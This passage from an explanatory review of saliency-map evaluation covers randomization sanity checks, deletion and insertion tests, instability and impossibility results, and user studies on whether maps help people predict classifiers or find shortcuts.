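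Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation, looked strikingly similar to that output. A map that traces a husky's ears may therefore show only where the edges in the photo are, not which parts of it the classifier used.

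### Objections to the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped develop integrated gradients, defended the method in *A Note about*, a reply to an early version of the study. About 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black, and with a black baseline each scores zero whatever the network's weights are. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between maps. If half the scores are zero in both maps and the rest are random positive numbers, the correlation is above 0.8.

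When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same picture have about the same correlation (0.42). When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero. So integrated gradients does respond to the weights, but a display that drops the signs can hide this. Sundararajan and Taly accept that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and that a careless display loses information.

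Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so both a trained network and a random one may highlight it. The maps would then look alike even if the method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a correct map for the trained network should differ from the random network's map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

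This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, although Yona and Greenfeld argue mainly from example maps. It doesn't show that the method is reliable on ordinary photographs, where it failed the test. They conclude more broadly that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, because both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it on their tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that unrelated noise gets close to the lowest possible SSIM, the similarity score the test uses to compare maps. A method that ignored the classifier and coloured pixels at random would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

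Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the lake should stay dark in the maps from before and after randomization. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy numbers past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of one such network, its class scores stayed correlated with the original ones. In tests that covered parts of the picture, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients, though it had ranked below them under randomization.

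### Where the randomization test stands now

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. On one network, this reduced the largest SSIM gap between methods only from 0.38 to 0.34, so the noise that averaging removes explains a small part of the original differences.

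The other repair avoids comparing maps altogether. It measures how disordered a map's scores are, using entropy, before and after randomizing the whole network:

score = (disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

If the disorder rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A higher score is better, because a map of a random network should contain less information. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was best on all four.

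Researchers still use the original test, but with less confidence in it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the test and its later variants as measures of fidelity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it without SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that the output of one of its own methods barely changed when the last three layers were random, and treats the test as one diagnostic among others.

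The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a small vision transformer, the maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern, so the map had hardly changed by that measure. But the rank correlation was negative, and the two maps shared only 10.9% of their top-scoring patches, about as many as expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

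*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient. This is fair if the comparison is sound and a trained and a random network should differ on the task. Under those conditions, a clear failure is a good reason to reject a method, but a pass rules out only the crudest faults.

### Highlights in a region the classifier cannot see

Grad-CAM passed the test, yet it can highlight parts of a picture that have no effect on the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by building a classifier that cannot use the bottom of any picture. They permanently set the weights connecting that region to the later layers to zero. The region covered 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture. The classifier still worked well, with the right label among its top five for 87% of test images.

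They then gave the classifier pictures with two objects of the same class, one in the visible area and one in the hidden strip. A faithful map would leave the strip dark. They measured strength as the square root of the summed squared values and divided the strength of the map in the strip by the strength of the whole map. The ratio for Grad-CAM was about 0.22. An evenly coloured map would score 0.49, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible area, but a user would still see highlights on an object the classifier had not used.

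Grad-CAM's fault comes from averaging the gradients. Suppose a feature map has a value of 1 at both the top and the bottom, and the gradient is 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 1 and gives both places a score of 1. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each value by its own gradient, gives the top 2 and the bottom 0. In the experiment, HiResCAM was the only one of eight related methods to score zero in the hidden strip.

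### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common tests of faithfulness change the picture and leave the network as it is. A deletion test removes patches from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and records the probability of the label after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores patches in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly if the map is faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues popularized both tests along with their saliency method, RISE.

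Suppose a photograph has four patches (snow, head, body and sky) and the classifier's probability for "wolf" is 0.9. Map A ranks the patches, from most to least important, as snow, head, body, sky, and map B ranks them as head, body, sky, snow.

| Test | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
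| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.325 |

The area under each curve is its average height, with straight lines joining the points. For map A's deletion curve, the averages of neighbouring points are 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, and their mean is 0.275. Map A scores better than map B on both tests, with a lower area for deletion and a higher one for insertion. This is the right result for a test of faithfulness, even though map B looks more sensible.

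Duplicate cues are a problem here too, because even a correct map's deletion curve stays flat until the last copy of the cue is removed.

### Pictures unlike the training data

If covering the snow with a grey square lowers the probability of "wolf" from 0.9 to 0.3, a deletion curve can't show whether the classifier relied on the snow or reacted to the square, since its training images contained no such squares. As squares cover more of the picture, it looks less like a photograph, and the classifier's output becomes less informative about how it treats real photographs.

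Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, the tester removes a percentage of the top-ranked pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what is left. Because the new classifiers are trained on images with blank areas, the blanks are no longer unfamiliar input. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% after removing the top 30% of pixels, but only to 80% after removing a random 30%, the pixels the map ranked highest contained useful information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that Hooker's team found several methods did hardly better than a random ranking.

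ROAR's weakness is that it tests a different classifier from the one the map explains. If the original classifier used snow and the tester removes the snow, a new classifier can learn to use the animal's muzzle. Accuracy then stays high, and the map gets a low score even though it was right about the original. The blank areas can also reveal the label, because a wolf-shaped hole still suggests "wolf". The tester also has to train new networks for every saliency method and every percentage of pixels removed.

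ROAD (Remove and Debias) keeps the original classifier and fills the gaps instead, replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This filling-in, called imputation, blurs the edges of the hole, so the picture looks less strange and the hole's outline reveals less information. ROAD needs no retraining, so it takes much less computation. The filling is still a guess, though, and a large smooth blur where an animal's head should be is also rare in real photographs.

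### A breast MRI study of evaluation choices

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much these choices matter on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans, removing patches by painting them black, painting them white, setting them to the darkest value in the scan, or using attention masking, which excludes them from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better.

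| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the maps did about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. All the areas are close to one third, the probability expected from guessing among three labels. The black patches probably disrupted the classifier so much that their location hardly mattered. With attention masking, the same maps clearly beat the random order.

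The top two methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, had nearly equal scores, and their confidence intervals overlapped in every column. Grad-CAM did a little better on insertion, and Gradient Attention Rollout on the first 30% of deletions. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on how the tester removes patches, which is an overstatement for these two methods. The more important finding is that a hospital using black patches, a reasonable-looking choice, would have thought that no map was any good.

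Averaging the maps over labels changed the order much more. Some attention-based methods produce one map for all three labels, so for a fair comparison the researchers also averaged the other methods' maps over the labels. Grad-CAM then fell from joint first to last, with a deletion area of 0.475, which was not clearly better than random. Much of its advantage had come from having a separate map for each label.

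The classifier was right on only 57% of the scans. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that a map should be faithful to a weak classifier too, but the ranking may differ for a stronger one.

Individual maps are even harder to score than methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) found that researchers calculate saliency metrics inconsistently and that the results for single maps can be statistically unreliable. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) tested many methods and metrics and concluded that existing evaluations rest on hidden assumptions and don't compare maps fairly. A developer who reports that one method "is more faithful" should therefore report how they removed the pixels, which label they used, and how a random removal order scored.

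### Maps that change when the label does not

A change to an image that is too small to see can alter the saliency map while the classifier's label stays the same. In 2019, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose what the new map looks like. Someone hiding a classifier's reliance on a shortcut could use such changes to move the highlights to a part of the image that wouldn't raise suspicion.

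This can happen because a function can be almost flat overall and still have steep ripples. Suppose the score is x + 0.01 sin(1000x), with the angle in radians. The gradient is 11 at x = 0 and about −8.9 at x = 0.003. The gradient map therefore switches from showing strong support to showing strong opposition, although the score has changed by less than 0.005.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on such changes for a network with one layer. Its score is H(w · x), where w holds the weights and H is a smooth function. If the picture changes from x to x′, then

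change in the gradient map ≤ (largest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. The map is steadier when the function curves less and the weights are smaller.

An unstable map can still be faithful. In the ripple example, the gradient does change sign, and the map shows this correctly. The instability comes from the function, and a steadier map would hide it. But a user who wants to know why the label is "wolf" has little use for an explanation that holds for this exact picture but not for one that looks identical.

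Maps also depend on settings unrelated to the classifier. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *SAM* that, for many methods, changing a common setting, or even the random seed, changes the map for the same picture. The usual average scores over a dataset don't reveal this, because the errors on individual pictures cancel out. Maps varied less for classifiers trained to resist small changes in the pixels.

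### Training networks for steadier maps

This kind of training is called adversarial training. At each step, software searches for the small change to a picture that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered picture. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra block that slightly blurs the classifier's feature maps. They measured the saliency maps on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three classifiers had labelled correctly.

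Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them change less when the researchers added random noise to the picture. But it worsened a second measure of stability, which compares how much the map changes with how much the class scores change. For gradient maps on pictures of clothing, this measure rose from 11.03 to 13.12 (lower is better), and blurring reduced it to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55, and blurring reduced it only to 2.54.

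Adversarial training made the classifiers less accurate. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the classifier got 96.3% of images right with ordinary training, 70.8% with adversarial training, and 66.6% with adversarial training and blurring. Few developers would accept nine times as many errors for a steadier map. The loss was smaller on the other two datasets, at about ten percentage points, and a developer who needs protection against attacks may already have accepted it. The new maps also apply only to the new network, so they can't help anyone understand a classifier that a hospital has already installed.

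### Different methods, different maps

Two methods may give different maps for the same picture and label. In one example from *qZACH-ViT*, a medical image of the eye, gradient and occlusion maps highlighted a narrow area near the bottom, while a version of Grad-CAM highlighted a wider area. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani, 2025) reports that methods often disagree on photographs of birds and everyday objects, with some marking only a small part of the object and others marking the background.

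Some disagreement between saliency methods is legitimate because they measure different things. Somani also measured mismatches between maps and object outlines, but these are weaker evidence of a fault, since a good classifier may need only the beak to recognize a bird.

Deletion scores don't always show which map to believe. In the MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar scores, but their maps looked noticeably different on scans without lesions. A user who sees only one map can't tell that a method with a similar score would have highlighted different regions.

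### What some maps cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which many people regard as a reason to trust them.

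The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the pixel can vary within a small range around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside that range, as a black image usually does. Second, the family of possible networks is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition.

A case with a single feature shows why completeness is a problem. Let x be the brightness of the snow, with 0 for a black baseline and 1 for the photograph. Three networks give these scores for "wolf":

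| Network | x = 0 | x = 0.8 | x = 1 | x = 1.2 | Score from any complete method | Gradient at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If straight lines connect the points, brighter snow raises the score in network A, lowers it in B and makes no difference in C. But a complete method has to give the snow 0.5 in all three, because the output is 0.5 higher at the photograph than at the baseline, so a user who sees 0.5 can't tell which network they have. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any number of features, and that two networks that behave identically near the photograph can get different scores.

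They state the result as a limit on any rule for drawing conclusions from the scores:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose a user wants to know whether a network responds to a small change in a pixel. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when there isn't, each for the worst-case network in the family. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

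This worst-case result shows that the score alone can't guarantee an answer, not that integrated gradients is wrong about most real classifiers. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested, on three sets of small pictures, whether maps could predict how the output would respond to changes in single pixels. All the methods they tried, including the gradient and LIME, did about as well as guessing. This is less serious than it sounds, because one pixel seldom matters much to an image classifier, and users look at whole regions. On tables of data with about ten features, the gradient and LIME often did much better than guessing, while integrated gradients and SHAP mostly did not.

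When features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across the models, and put every feature in order.

### Questions with reliable answers

Saliency methods can still answer narrower questions. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a pixel, as the last column of the table illustrates. If the network is linear, all the common methods describe it correctly. A complete method divides the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline among the pixels, although users often read more into the scores.

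For larger changes, the dependable approach is to make the change and run the classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change too steeply. With n random changes to one pixel, the chance of detecting a real effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect of interest, δ is the size of the change and L is the steepest possible slope. If the effect of interest is a 1% change in the output from a 5% change in the pixel, and the slope is at most 1, the fraction is 0.4 and five runs give a 92% chance of detecting it. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray, the estimate is roughly 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%.

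That figure is for a guarantee about every combination of small changes. A user who only wants to know whether removing the watermark changes the output needs just one run, on a copy of the image with the watermark edited out. The result holds only for that edit, which has to look natural, but the user doesn't have to interpret a map.

### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful map doesn't show which property of a region the classifier used, which most users want to know. It gives each place in the picture one value, but every place has a colour and a texture and belongs to a shape. Suppose one classifier recognizes lemons by their yellow colour and another by their outline and pitted skin. Both maps may highlight the whole lemon, so a user couldn't predict from them that the first classifier would accept a yellow tennis ball or that the second might recognize a lemon in a black-and-white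 photograph.

A gradient map that kept separate values for red, green and blue might give a clue about colour, but it wouldn't identify a texture or a shape, because those depend on how neighbouring pixels relate to each other.

Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that saliency maps give too little information to explain how accurate a network is, how its classes relate to each other, or what happens when someone modifies the image.

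The wolf classifier's map has the same limitation. It shows that the snow mattered, but not whether the classifier used the whiteness, the smooth texture or the lack of grass. Each would cause different mistakes; a classifier that relied on whiteness might call a husky on a white carpet a wolf. To find out which it used, a developer has to change one property and keep the others, for example by tinting the snow brown without altering its texture, and see whether the "wolf" score falls.

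## What people can do with a saliency map

A saliency map is useful only if it lets people do something they couldn't do with the picture and the label alone. Researchers have tested whether maps help people predict a classifier's output for new pictures, tell its correct labels from its wrong ones, and discover that it relies on a shortcut. The best-known experiments, from 2019 to 2022, used networks that are now old. Studies from 2026 have tighter controls or newer networks, but they also find that many people can't reliably predict an AI's output from an explanation.

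### Predicting the output for a new picture

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new picture. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat in seven pictures and a horse in seven others. With each picture, they saw 12 similar ones and the network's results for them. The network had found the animal in six of the 12, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in three.

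Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the picture they were asked about. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

Participants with maps made 60.7% of their predictions correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The absolute numbers are hard to interpret because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, rightly or wrongly, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but only 46.9% of its false detections and 36.7% of its misses.

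The maps did change what people noticed. When asked what the network responded to, participants with maps mostly named features a map can highlight, such as ears and legs. These made up 84% of the features they mentioned, compared with 55% for participants without maps, who mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which can affect the output but aren't confined to one part of the picture. The maps also helped little with animals the network had missed, because they highlighted hardly anything.

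In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,150 participants and three classifiers. The first told wolves from huskies by the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third was a standard network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

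In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures. Some saw maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the tests. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the third test for some of the methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of a picture.

| Classifier | No map | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
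|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky | 62.9% | 73.3% | 78.0% | 84.1% |
| Two plant families | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% | 82.4% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 58.2% | 61.4% | 54.1% |

On wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM users were right 1.34 times as often over all three tests as people without maps. Of the six methods tested, only SmoothGrad helped significantly on both wolves and leaves, and none helped on foxes. A control group saw overlays that marked eye-catching areas without using the classifier. They did about as well as people with no overlay, so adding an overlay was not enough by itself to make people learn more.

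Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. Snow and grass look different, so highlighting the background is almost enough to explain the output, but highlighting the ears of two similar foxes doesn't show what about the ears matters. Maps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. It is plausible, but the evidence comes from three pairs of classes that also differed in other ways.

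### Telling right labels from wrong ones

Most users see the classifier's label and have to decide whether to accept it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave this task to 320 lay people in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Participants saw a photograph, a label and the classifier's confidence in it, and answered yes or no. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of animals and objects, and the rest judged dog breeds.

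Some participants also saw a saliency map, made with Grad-CAM or with a method that searches for the small area that best preserves the label's score. Others saw a map from a program that finds the main object in a photograph without using the classifier. Another group saw nearest examples, the three closest training pictures of the predicted class.

On unaltered ImageNet photographs, a simple rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and the best group with maps was right 88.8% of the time. Maps therefore helped, but not necessarily by explaining the classifier, because people who saw maps from the object-finding program, which were unrelated to the classifier, also beat the simple rule by about six points or more.

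The benefit disappeared for dog breeds. The simple rule was right 81.1% of the time. People shown only a confidence score, or a score and a map, did worse. Only people shown nearest examples beat the rule, at 82.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a case that shows why examples can work better. The classifier labelled a bee-eater, a colourful bird, "lorikeet". The Grad-CAM map highlighted the bird, which didn't help the user judge whether it was a lorikeet. The nearest examples showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so the user could reject the label. Like a citation, the examples gave users something outside the picture to check the label against.

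Examples are less helpful when users can't tell the classes apart. A third of the study's pictures contained small alterations designed to fool the classifier. On altered dog photographs, both maps and examples tended to make people accept wrong labels, since a Bernese mountain dog looks much like a Gordon setter to a lay person. Across all the dog pictures, people shown examples were right 57.2% of the time, and people shown only a confidence score 61.7%. In a small test on ImageNet pictures with 11 AI researchers, those shown examples did better than those shown Grad-CAM maps (76.7% against 68.0%), but each group had only five or six people.

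*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. The researchers hid the names of the labels so that participants had to rely on the explanations, because someone who knows birds can reject "lorikeet" without an explanation. In one task, participants saw a picture and one explanation and judged whether the classifier's prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

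No group judged the predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show how much of this belief came from the maps. The maps gave people little help in telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible labels and chose the label they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly for 71.2% of the birds that the classifier had labelled correctly. For the birds it had mislabelled, where users most need help, they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

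The study also included BagNet, a classifier that adds up the evidence in a map for each label and picks the label with the highest total. To find BagNet's choice, participants only had to pick the reddest of four maps. They did so about half the time when BagNet had labelled the bird correctly and 30% of the time when it had not. Maps for similar labels evidently look much the same to people.

Prototype explanations did somewhat better than Grad-CAM on the first task. With ProtoPNet, people believed 73.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones, although their ratings of how similar two patches looked were not reliably related to the network's. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the network's similarity scores, which such a classifier uses in choosing a label.

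### Why a map on the object looks right

People tend to judge a map by where they would look themselves. Most people would look at the head to recognize a husky or a wolf, so a map that highlights the head seems sensible for either label. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was correct.

Such a map can be weak evidence of whether a label is right. Suppose a classifier is right 75% of the time, and its maps fall on the animal for 90% of its right labels and 80% of its wrong ones. If a map falls on the animal, the chance that the label is right rises only from 75% to 77%. If the map misses the animal, the chance drops to 60%, so the label is still more likely right than wrong.

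Users may assume that a sensible-looking map shows what the classifier used, which confuses plausibility with faithfulness. They may also assume that a classifier that used a sensible part of the image must have reached the right answer, but it can be wrong even when the map is perfectly faithful. Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute their participants' trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Showing a map next to a label can encourage users to look for reasons why the label could be right.

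People also like having explanations. Participants in the same study said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it was more accurate. On average, it had to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, where a misleading explanation would do the most harm.

Some tests of saliency methods score maps by how well they match human attention. The pointing game, a common measure, counts a map as correct if its brightest point falls inside a box that people drew around the object. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the parts of a painting relevant to a label such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked seven saliency maps. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people tried to name an object from a map and the part of the picture it left visible. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200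 people judged which object in a picture a map was for.

These are reasonable ways to test whether a map is readable or points to the right object, but they can't show whether the classifier used the highlighted area. The map that exposed the wolf classifier would fail the pointing game because its brightest point was on the snow.

### Whether better-scoring maps help more

Developers usually choose between saliency methods by mathematical scores, which are cheaper than experiments with people. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches. They divided 166 graduates in information and communication technology into three groups and showed each group maps from one method (Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation). For each of 12 kinds of object, participants studied three maps, estimated how often the classifier got that kind of object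 right, and predicted which of six more pictures it would label correctly.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical measures on which it scored best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Grad-CAM users made the best accuracy estimates, but guided backpropagation scored best on most of the mathematical comparisons, including the deletion test. The differences between the groups were small, and on single pictures Grad-CAM was significantly better only than LIME. Every group had maps, so it is possible that none of the three methods helped. The displays also differed, because Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph and guided backpropagation's map had no photograph behind it, though every group saw the original picture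 above the map.

The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the maps or how satisfied they were with them, so asking users whether they liked a map would not have revealed which one helped most.

Guided backpropagation is a doubtful choice for regulatory audits, because an auditor needs a map that depends on what the network learned, and the method failed the original randomization test. Kares and colleagues suggest that it may suit these audits, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive.

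Earlier studies had also found little connection between scores and usefulness. In the experiment with wolves, leaves and foxes, methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. In the study with nearest examples, the overlap between a map and the object correlated at best weakly with people's accuracy (r = 0.22).

These findings don't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the methods in these studies differed in how their maps looked as well as in their faithfulness, and the scores may not measure faithfulness well. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided both problems in a preregistered experiment with 200 people. They used line graphs of artificial data instead of photographs, so participants had no familiar objects to rely on. A simulated AI sorted each graph into class A or class B using a known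 stretch of the line. A heat map highlighted a stretch that overlapped with the one the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group.

Participants practiced on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted which class the AI would assign to 20 more, with the heat maps still visible. Those whose maps overlapped 70% or 55% with the correct ones did worse than those with fully correct maps. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and going from 70% down to 55% made no further difference. The accuracy of a map matters, but a small improvement in its faithfulness score may make no difference to users.

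Even with perfect heat maps, only some participants predicted the AI's output well. Some of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their performance only when the heat maps were perfect.

An explanation that differs from the classifier can also mislead people directly. *AtomEx* (2026) explained vision transformers with scorecards instead of saliency maps and asked people to predict the model's yes-or-no answers for 24 photographs. Their predictions were correct 60.4% of the time. For the three photographs where the scorecard indicated "yes" but the model answered "no", participants predicted "yes" 70% of the time. Three photographs are too few for a precise estimate, and participants leaned towards "yes" in general, but the result is consistent with people following the explanation even when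 it is wrong about the model.

### Finding shortcuts

Developers have used saliency maps to discover serious faults in classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers that both recognized horses well in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. LRP maps for a deep neural network highlighted the horse and rider. For the other, an older design, some maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

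The researchers then tested what the maps suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's output for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The title of their paper refers to a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions.

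Reading maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote software that groups similar maps across a whole collection. The older classifier's maps for horse pictures fell into four groups: one highlighted a horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The software also revealed that the neural network had learned to use padding at the edges of pictures as evidence for "aeroplane". The developers had added the padding to make pictures square, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through maps for all 20 categories by hand.

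In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can find a shortcut they don't already suspect. They trained classifiers to rely on a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and checked that adding this feature to a picture switched the label more than 85% of the time. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained an AI model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

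| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Shortcut classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Shortcut classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The concept scores measure how strongly a classifier responds to features that the developer names in advance. Only participants who had these scores and a warning rejected the shortcut classifier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know about the shortcut. That conclusion is a little too strong for saliency maps, which lowered the median rating of the shortcut classifier from 4 to 3 even without a warning. But a 3 is neutral, and a hospital or company would need a clearer signal to reject a classifier.

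The maps also raised false alarms. For dog photographs with a tag, the researchers compared each gradient map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.71 for classifiers that used the tag and 0.76 for classifiers that didn't. So a highlighted tag isn't enough to show that a classifier relies on the tag.

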